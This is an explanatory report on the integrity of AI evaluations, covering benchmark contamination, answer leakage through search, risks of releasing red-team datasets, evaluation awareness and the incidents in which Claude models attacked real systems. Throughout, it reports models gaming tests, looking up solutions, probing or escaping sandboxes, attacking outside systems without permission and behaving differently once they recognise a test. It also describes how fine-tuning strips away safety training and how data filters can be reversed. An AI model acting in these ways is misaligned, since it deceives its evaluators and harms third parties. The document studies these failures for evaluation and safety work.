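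- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates artificial text for the comparison. It was right in only 12 cases, because a typical benchmark contains too little text to imitate well.

A method that works in principle can still miss a leak if the benchmark is small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate the smallest share of leaked questions that an audit is likely to detect:

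smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

Here m is the number of questions, and e is the average difference between the detector's scores for seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations. The formula allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and requires an 80% chance of catching a real leak. With 500 questions and e = 0.5, the audit can reliably detect a leak only if the model has seen at least 22% of the questions. If e is 0.2, the share rises to 56%. In the researchers' trials, the formula was unreliable when the required sample was small, and simulating the actual test worked better. A finding of "no evidence of contamination" means little unless the auditor also reports how large a leak the audit could have missed.

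Another common approach is to reword the questions. If a model does better on the published wording than on a fresh one, it has probably seen the original. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, audited five open models this way, using 200 school mathematics problems and 200 science questions, and found no sign of contamination. To check what the method can detect, they then trained four models on the published wording of 100 questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording, but also by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen.

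An audit that compares the two wordings would detect only the remaining 6 points and miss an estimated 76% of the effect (95% interval 50% to 113%), because the models had mostly learned the questions, not just their wording. A clean result can therefore rule out a large advantage from having seen the exact wording, but not from having studied the questions.

Release dates are also an unreliable guide to contamination. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) found that GPT models' success on programming problems varied with the problems' release dates and how often they appeared on GitHub, which they took as strong evidence of contamination. But Zhang, Dev and colleagues later showed in *Test of Time* that the pattern depends heavily on how the questions are written. Questions generated by a language model and fill-in-the-blank questions taken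 from the same material gave very different trends.

### Answers found by search

A model with web access can find the answers during the test, even if the benchmark came out after the model's training ended. Han and colleagues at Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind HLE, measured how often this happened with three of Perplexity's search agents. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face page with the benchmark's name in its address.

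| Benchmark | Questions affected, depending on the agent |
|---|---|
| HLE | 3.36–3.44% |
| GPQA | 1.90–4.15% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.99–1.20% |

When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. So few questions were affected that this changes the total HLE score by at most about half a point, but the leading models on such a test may be only a point or two apart.

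Their check missed copies on any other website. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used a language model to judge whether the pages themselves gave away the answer. They tested agents on six sets of medical questions, many taken from exams that study websites reprint. On one set, MedMCQA, the agent Tongyi Deep Research retrieved the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions (24%).

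The rate also depends on the agent. On another question set, MedQA, Tongyi retrieved the answers to fewer than 3% of the questions, while Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of the 100 questions the researchers sampled. Han and colleagues had found that Gemini's search tool almost never returned a Hugging Face page, so a check limited to that site could have missed these pages.

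Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination can raise scores by up to 4%, but this figure is less secure. It matches the gap on 149 HLE questions, where Tongyi scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions for which its searches returned no suspicious address. The agent retrieved an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, so copied answers can't explain the whole gap. The questions without suspicious addresses may also be harder. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions where suspicious addresses appeared.

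A better way to measure the effect is to remove the leak and test again. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. An improved detector flagged 11 answers that a team of Claude agents had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions. The agents still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single agent, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers as wrong without rerunning the questions, which may have been too harsh, since Claude might have answered some of them correctly without the leak.

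Access that evaluators grant for other reasons can also expose answers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST let agents use the internet during SWE-bench Verified so they could install software. In two cases, o3 used this access to read a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 found solutions online three times and o3 once.

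Models try to cheat more often than they succeed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests, often by searching the internet for solutions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its AI monitor may miss cases. It also has people read the transcripts behind its published results to check that cheating hasn't inflated them.

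A configuration error made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service. It failed, but the attempt set off a security alert. Asking models afterwards is not a reliable check, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

### Fixes left in the task files

Blocking internet access doesn't stop an agent from finding an answer that is already in the sandbox. NIST's evaluators discovered that agents had found one Cybench flag in an accidentally included configuration file. The problem is more systematic in coding tests. Evaluators build a task by returning a software project's code to its state just before a bug was fixed, but the project's change history may still contain the fix.

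*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found such histories in the public version of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The researchers ran the same tasks with and without the later changes. Without them, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, and GPT-5.4's fell by 3.32 points. When the researchers told two Qwen models to inspect the history, the leak raised their scores by 17 and 21 points. The effect therefore depends on whether a model inspects the history, which makes comparisons between models unfair.

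SWE-bench-Multilingual had the same fault, because its clean-up code worked only on Python projects. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that after the researchers removed the later history, none of eight models scored higher and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points.

Evaluators can fix this by deleting only the later changes or by deleting the whole history. The first option is more realistic, since a real programmer can see a project's past but not its future. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) takes the second because an old bug sometimes returns, and the past then contains a fix that the agent can copy. In one trial with the history left in, an agent looked up the earlier fix and reproduced it almost line for line. A human programmer might sensibly do the same, so whether that counts as cheating depends on whether the test is meant to measure repairing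 software or working out a fix unaided.

### METR's two security incidents

Evaluators also hold keys to models and records of what those models did, and outsiders may want both. METR (2026) sorts this material into four categories, from least to most sensitive:

| Category | Data | Access keys |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Transcripts and results already released | None listed |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts from public models | Keys to public models |
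| Sensitive model access | Results and transcripts from private models, or containing hidden reasoning | Keys to private models, hidden reasoning or models without the usual safeguards |
| Highly sensitive information | Model designs, training methods, release dates, internal incidents | None listed |

The categories mainly reflect how confidential a model is, not how dangerous its output is, so a public model's transcript would count as generic even if it contained a working attack. METR notes that the list is simplified.

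In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by AI. A fault had silently disabled the app's login requirement. An attacker found the server and got one of the agents to reveal its access key to METR's account for public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits.

METR did not notice at first because its own tests use models heavily and often produce strange errors. The developer had also given METR free credits, so METR received no bill that might have alerted it, and the key had no spending limit. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and restricted the use of its keys on personal machines.

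The second incident involved more sensitive data, though METR believes nobody took any. In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, possibly to access leading models. Around the same time, it had accidentally exposed a database query tool through its public transcript viewer. The tool was supposed to return only published data, but a bug could give access to unpublished records. Those records should all have come from non-sensitive models, but someone had loaded some sensitive model data by mistake.

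An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had probed the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. METR had switched the tool off after the first warning, then turned it back on a few days later without noticing the bug.

In February, METR had described access controls that let its researchers see transcripts only from models they were authorised to use. Those controls covered its evaluation platform, but the exposed transcripts were in a separate database. METR now runs its public services on separate infrastructure so that a mistake in one of them can't expose internal data. This separation would limit the damage if somebody misfiled a transcript again.

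Suppliers are another weak point. Tom's Hardware reported that hackers allegedly stole about 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, a recruitment company that also handles data for AI developers.

### Public tests and private ones

Evaluators could keep their questions private, as OpenAI now recommends for new benchmarks. Private tests stay valid longer because developers can't train on them by accident and agents can't look up the answers. But outsiders found most of the faults described above because they could inspect the tasks.

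OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then examined its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automated review classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, so the model with the best reported score, 80.3%, must have passed some of those tasks, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses or memory. If the tasks had been private, outsiders would have seen only the high score.

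A private test can still be flawed. NIST uses a partly private version of CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, and still found that models could satisfy its grader without exploiting the intended vulnerability. Private tests can also leak, as happened when OpenAI's agents uploaded CyberGym's archive. Even an ordinary run can expose the questions, because an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers sends the developer every question and has to trust it not to keep them.

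Publishing transcripts creates a similar conflict. Wang, Zhang and colleagues want evaluators to release agents' search records so that others can check for copied answers. Han and colleagues released their own but warn that shared logs can spread the questions further.

A benchmark can also have a public part and a private part. Anyone can check the public questions for errors, and a large gap between a model's scores on the two parts suggests contamination. GSM1k allows a similar comparison, using new problems written to match GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Opoku and Banahene note that some families of models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while others did about equally well on both sets.

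But the private questions must be as hard as the public ones. On another benchmark, HellaSwag, rewording alone produced a gap of about 21 points in models that had not trained on the test. Evaluators can check for this by giving both sets to a model they know has seen neither. After replacing private questions, they can also publish the old ones so that outsiders can check past results, unless the questions are hazardous.

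## Training experiments: what red-team datasets can teach

Old coding benchmark questions can be published so that others can check past scores, but the owner of a red-team dataset first has to ask whether publishing it would be a capability leak. Researchers can partly answer this by training a model on such material, or on text with that material removed, and testing what the model can then do.

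A red-team dataset can contain four kinds of material. A question mostly shows what its author considers dangerous, although a very specific one can hint at a method. A correct answer supplies knowledge, especially if an expert has checked it. A successful attack prompt lets anyone who uses it get hazardous information from a safeguarded model until the developer fixes the weakness, though the prompt itself contains none. A model's harmful reply may be accurate, wrong or merely offensive, and often only an expert can tell which.

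### Three release decisions

In August 2022, Anthropic published 38,961 conversations in which 324 crowdworkers tried to make chat models behave badly. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives the arguments for and against releasing them. Researchers could use the conversations to study attacks and build filters, and few could afford to collect their own. The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. But anyone could use the data to train a harmful model, and the data might expose unknown weaknesses in models already in use. Anthropic consulted academics and people at three other companies and decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. It would have preferred a neutral forum for such decisions.

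Some crowdworkers asked how to make weapons or drugs. Anthropic did not know whether these workers had the expertise to judge the replies, so it couldn't say how much hazardous knowledge the dataset contained.

The conversations could also leak personal data. Anthropic found a cluster of 916 attacks that tried to extract personal information. It ran a filter for patterns such as addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers, checked a sample by hand, and removed every conversation the filter caught. The models had invented some of these details, such as a nonexistent address, but Anthropic could not easily check others. Because this kind of filter looks for formats, it can miss details that identify a person in ordinary words. Anthropic warned that some personal information might remain. It also kept the unfiltered original, which still needs protection.

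Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to publish a test of hazardous knowledge without publishing the knowledge itself. *The WMDP Benchmark* describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 about biology, 2,225 about hacking and 412 about chemistry. Each question covers something that leads up to, is closely related to or is part of the dangerous knowledge. The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more experts check each biology and chemistry question, and had the whole set assessed against US export controls.

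This screening removed 122 biology questions, which the team kept as a private test. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers tried to erase the models' hazardous knowledge. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the private ones, though the evidence comes from only two models.

The team controlled its collection of source papers more tightly than the questions it wrote from them. The papers for the biology questions were listed in PubMed, a public index of medical research. Researchers who want the collection must fill in a form, CAIS and SecureBio's *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, and agree not to share it beyond their named collaborators.

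SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) did not openly release their Virology Capabilities Test (2025). They worked with 57 expert virologists to develop its 322 questions about solving practical laboratory problems, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes, but its answers are hard to find. Virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports. A published answer key would therefore contain information that even specialists could not readily look up. However, anyone with access to o3 could already get many of the same answers, though without knowing which were right.

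### Harmful examples that remove refusals

Fine-tuning gives a finished model a little more training on new examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples could undo a chat model's safety training. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the model's safety, but less.

A dataset this small can't contain the facts for every subject on which the model stops refusing after fine-tuning. The model already had that knowledge, and fine-tuning made it provide it in its answers. Those answers can still give a new ability to someone who lacks the knowledge.

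This finding makes a large published collection of harmful replies seem less dangerous, at least as a tool for removing refusals, because an attacker could write the examples in an afternoon if only a handful are needed.

### Narrow harmful data and wider misbehaviour

Harmful examples can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code could give disturbing answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), later experiments produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models using bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports.

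The effect can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%.

However, the effect does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the original result in GPT-4o and then tried 12 openly available models, using several random starting points for each. Only two of the 12 consistently became misaligned, and larger models were more susceptible. They attribute the effect to training for too long. When they fine-tuned models on medical data, stopping early prevented the spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

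Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, got less encouraging results from changing the training schedule. They tried several schedules on one fine-tuning task and found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well but behaved better outside it. The two results are compatible if stopping early means learning the narrow task slightly less well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict how it would answer particular questions afterwards, which may partly explain why models differ so much.

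A developer can therefore damage a model by training it on red-team transcripts that contain no hazardous facts. But these experiments used brief training on concentrated harmful data. The same conversations might have a much weaker effect if they were scattered through trillions of words of ordinary text, as the Jones Foods transcripts were. A model that starts recommending reckless investments has also become less trustworthy without becoming more skilled, so the damage is not in itself a capability leak.

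### Keeping knowledge out of a model

Researchers can test whether hazardous text gives a model knowledge it would otherwise lack by training one model with the text and another without it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, a program searched every document for terms linked to hazardous biology. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every document with at least two such terms, which was 8.42% of the main training set. In a gentler version, they restored flagged documents from the last stage of training if a small AI classifier labeled them harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

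O'Brien and colleagues measured the result on WMDP-Bio, but first had to fix flaws in the test. A model that always chose the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, compared with 25% expected by chance. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also created a version in which the model never sees the options together. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance level. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

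The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the papers behind WMDP-Bio. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added to finished models, usually failed within a few hundred training steps, while the filtered models substantially resisted the fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid one of the older safeguards but taught the filtered models no hazardous biology.

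Filtering did not stop a model from using facts supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a paper's abstract along with a question about it, the models answered well. A published answer key could work the same way, since an attacker can paste the relevant part into a prompt without training the model.

The experiment shows that models learn this knowledge from text and that removing the text can prevent them from learning it. It provides little evidence about any single red-team dataset, because the strict filter removed about one document in twelve.

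Two teams have since made filtering stronger, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous capabilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing computation by a factor of only about 30. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models.

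Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match one trained on unfiltered data. At about a billion parameters, the model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while the one with negative training as well needed 2.09 million. That is about twenty times as many, but still only about the length of a few hundred research papers.

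In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of reversing a filter in dollars. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins and how mutations affect them, but about as good on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, with less than $80 of computing even for the largest model. They also estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had a suitable dataset. Computing is therefore a weak barrier, and much of the protection depends on how hard the data are to get.

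### When a test doubles as training material

A test of hazardous knowledge can itself serve as training data. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes an experiment on models that had undergone unlearning, further training meant to erase particular knowledge. The researchers split one such test, WMDP-Bio, into 1,020 questions for training and 255 for testing. None of the unlearning methods they tried withstood training on the 1,020 questions when the learning rate was high enough. The models had not seen the 255 test questions during this training, so they were not simply repeating memorised answers.

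But the training questions may not have taught the models much biology. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a small number of relevant examples fully restored what models had supposedly unlearned, while irrelevant examples did not. Examples about biology also restored knowledge of hacking, and vice versa. Biology questions don't contain facts about hacking, so the models must still have had that knowledge.

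A model that never had the knowledge, by contrast, can learn only the facts contained in the questions and answers it trains on. Opoku and Banahene's models learned such facts when trained on 100 questions, and their scores also rose on reworded versions.

A scored environment does not have that limit. ExploitGym, for example, has tasks, a place to attempt them and a program that checks for success, so a developer could use it for reinforcement learning and reward captured flags. The grader doesn't need a worked solution, so the model can learn methods that nobody wrote into the test. The model can only learn this way if some attempts succeed. The 198 tasks that no model solved in OpenAI's tests would have provided no successful attacks, though the grader could still have rewarded cheating.

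Training logs like OpenAI's can't separate the effect of a particular environment from a general rise in skill, so measuring how much ability the environment adds takes an experiment. Researchers could train one copy of a model in the environment and another for equally long on unrelated tasks, then compare them on new hacking tasks with a different harness. The second copy controls for general practice at being an agent, and the different harness controls for familiarity with the test.

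Publishing an environment of hacking tasks also helps small groups more than large developers, which can build their own. A small group may not have the expertise to write hundreds of tasks with working graders.

### From a model's score to harm by a person

All these experiments test models, usually small ones, on substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues point out that a high WMDP score does not make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of an attack. A low score is more informative, since a model that lacks the basic facts probably can't help much. *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the Virology Capabilities Test does not measure whether a model could help someone carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

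Scores can also rise without any gain in knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately false biology to the training data, expecting the models to become more ignorant. The models' scores on hazardous biology often went up instead. The researchers suspect that the right vocabulary in the false documents made the models better at guessing.

A person who wants to cause harm also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet converts a change in a protein model's scores into a level of biological risk. The experiments could also underestimate the danger, because an attacker may find a cheaper method than those the researchers tried.

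Researchers would have to test people to measure how much a dataset helps them, because a model's score can't show this. They could give one group the dataset and another only ordinary internet access, then have both attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. The difference between the groups' results would show how much the dataset helped.

### Is the material already public?

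The main argument for releasing a red-team dataset is that its contents are already public. Li and colleagues made this argument about some of the riskier topics in WMDP, which they thought even a low-skilled person could research online. People could also train a harmful model without Anthropic's 2022 dataset. Two months before its release, an independent researcher had trained one on posts from an abusive web forum.

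But scattered information is harder to use than a finished collection. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think that gathering good data could become the main obstacle for someone trying to reverse a filter. Based on WMDP's cost, they guess that it might take tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times the price of the computing. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much effort an effective dataset takes.

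Labels make a collection more useful. Anthropic's conversations come with ratings of how well each attack worked and automatic scores for harmfulness, so a user can pick out the worst ones in seconds. The attack ratings are imperfect because reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Maiwald and colleagues chose not to release their sorted protein data, although every sequence in it came from a public source.

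*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared different training data for restoring what models had unlearned. The exact examples that the models were supposed to forget worked best, and indirect substitutes recovered far less. This suggests that access to a particular dataset can matter even when similar text is easy to find. However, the comparison favours the exact examples because it measured recall of that same content.

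The strength of the "already public" argument therefore depends on what the recipient already has. If a model has the knowledge but refuses to share it, a few examples from anywhere may be enough to elicit it, and withholding a large dataset achieves little. If the model never learned the subject, a well-chosen collection could save an attacker most of the work. The argument is strong for viral proteins, because public databases have already collected and organised the sequences. It is weaker for the Virology Capabilities Test, because experts struggled to find its answers online.

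Developers who leave virology out of their training data face the same problem. Others can download the model and fine-tune it on whatever virology data remains on the web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes. Pannu, a researcher quoted in the article, wants legitimate scientists to have access to such data but opposes anonymous, untraceable downloads. She said in February 2026 that there was no expert-backed guidance on which data are dangerous enough to restrict, so some developers were making their best guess.

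## Experiments on what realism changes

The main argument for realistic tests is that a model may recognise an artificial test and behave differently in it, so the result may not predict what the model does in real use. Experiments support the first step of this argument much better than the second.

### Can models recognise a test?

According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025 of how well models distinguish tests from real use. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

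Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues repeated the exercise with more recent tests and 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. However, the measurement is easy to get wrong, because a question that reveals one model's awareness can leave another scoring near chance. The models also tended to judge conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini, so some of what looks like awareness of tests is a reaction to writing style.

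Models can recognize many tests as tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real conversations. It correctly labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test, and mislabeled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests. Its reasoning relied largely on format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the mislabeled conversations came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

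Of these clues, an evaluator only needs to remove the ones that real use lacks. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if real users set the same kinds of task, those tasks will make the model just as suspicious in real use, so the test is still a reasonable guide to how it behaves there.

Models don't always mention that they have recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six openly available models. In every model, the classifier distinguished test questions from real chats with a score above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a test of honesty contained no sign that the model knew it was being tested. Models were hardly more likely to mention a test on the questions where their internal activity looked most test-like. A transcript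 in which the model never mentions being tested is therefore weak evidence that it thought the situation was real.

Models can also become more aware of being tested without any training aimed at that. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a part of o3's training that was meant only to improve the model's abilities. In tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, the share of runs in which o3 wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during this training.

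### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The simplest experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The models mentioned being tested more often, and their bias fell sharply. A test with this note would have made the models look much less biased than they were.

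Other experiments have found little effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. These results don't necessarily conflict with the first, because a note about testing behaviour gives a model a reason to watch its conduct, while a model that only notices an exam-style question may have no reason to answer differently.

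The effect also depends on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that a model's belief about whether the user is testing what it can do or what it will refuse to do predicts whether it complies. A model has a reason to comply with a harmful request if it thinks the request is a skills test, and to refuse if it thinks it is a safety test. OpenAI describes how a model could recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards obedience, when the right answer was to disobey a dangerous instruction. In one test OpenAI tracked during o3's training, the model reasoned more and more about oversight but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

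Recognizing a test can therefore bias a model's results in either direction. The model may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks its actions will have no consequences. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

Researchers have tried to correct for a model's awareness of being tested by steering it, or changing its internal activity while it works. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then steered it into behaving during a test as it did with real users. They had trained in the difference themselves, so they knew how the model should behave once steered. Nobody knows how an ordinary model would behave if it were unaware of the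 test, and steering may change more than awareness. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that strengthening internal features linked to flattery raised one model's awareness about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming. Suppressing awareness might therefore also change how eager the model is to please.

Evaluators can also tell the model that it isn't in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce a marker when it recognised a test. The markers almost disappeared when the prompt said that the scenario was not an evaluation. Saying that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, since developers can test a deployed model too. But telling a model that a test is not an evaluation is false, and false statements can make a test more dangerous, as the false statement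 about internet access may have done in Anthropic's incidents.

### Replaying an incident with different evidence

Those incidents also let researchers study models that had attacked real systems. Anthropic used resampling to find out what had driven the attacks. Its researchers gave the model a transcript up to a chosen point and let it continue many times, then changed one piece of evidence and repeated the process. The replays were not connected to the real systems, so when one ran for several steps, another Claude model simulated the replies to the model's commands. An AI grader counted how often the model continued the attack.

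The researchers chose two points before Mythos 5 published its malicious package and added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates, or signs that it was fake. With signs of reality added at the later point, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays whichever evidence it saw.

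Mythos 5's behavior changed only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. It then never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to access also worked, but the effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since then. The runs in these incidents lasted for hundreds or thousands of steps, so a single instruction at the start may have little influence by the end.

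Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was a real company, and more proof of this made almost no difference. Signs that it had no permission made a large one:

| Evidence added | Only read pages or data | Went further, e.g. changed data or tried to get past a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| Record showing that the company was years old | 50% | 16.7% |
| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% |
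| Note from the test's operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised, the model answered yes 75% of the time. When asked who had given that permission, it always acknowledged that it had none. It raised the question unprompted in only 1.5% of replays.

These experiments suggest that adding realistic detail to a test may matter less than stating clearly what is real and what is allowed. Evaluators can state both without connecting the test to anything real. But the replays started from transcripts in which the models had already spent a long time on their attacks. A model starting afresh might respond differently to the same evidence.

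### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. If that were the whole explanation, good evidence that the systems were real should have stopped them. This was roughly true of the internal research model. It always backed off within ten steps when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never did when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

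The explanation fits Mythos 5 much less well, because the model carried on after admitting that the target might be real. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the evidence pointed to a real system. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, since the copies had to answer the question, while the original model could ignore it and did so 27% of the time. But the original described its surroundings as simulated 72% of the time, so it was misreading much of the evidence as well as overlooking it.

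Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos 5's reasoning had been biased towards the answer that let it continue, and that the model had been reckless about the chance of being wrong. It is less clear whether the model knew the situation was real while calling it a simulation. A tool that translates internal activity into words found hints of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation. The tool's output is sometimes fabricated, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

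Opus 4.7's mistaken belief was about permission. Its written reasoning had already described the company as real, which contradicted the July explanation. Mythos 5's written reasoning mostly supported that explanation, so Anthropic needed experiments such as the replays to see that the explanation was inadequate.

The replays also suggest an easy precaution, which is to let a model end a broken task without penalty. The research model had begun attacking strangers after its assigned target shut down. When Anthropic replayed that moment with instructions that allowed this, the model gave up within four steps every time. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task eight times, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working.

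### Rebuilding the incidents in simulation

Resampling starts in the middle of a run, so it can't show how often a model would get into that position by itself. Anthropic therefore also built simulated versions of the incidents and ran several models through them from the beginning. An AI auditor simulated the outside world and tried to draw out bad behaviour. In one scenario, a capture-the-flag task had no solution within its permitted scope. A run counted as severely harmful if the model, for example, faked an identity, planted a malicious package or broke into an outside system. In another scenario, the model had ordinary software work that it could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

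| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag task | Attempts to escape in ordinary software work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the first scenario, but no better than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs. The models ranked differently in the second scenario, so neither result is a general measure of how dangerous a model is. In a third scenario, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, none of the released models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs.

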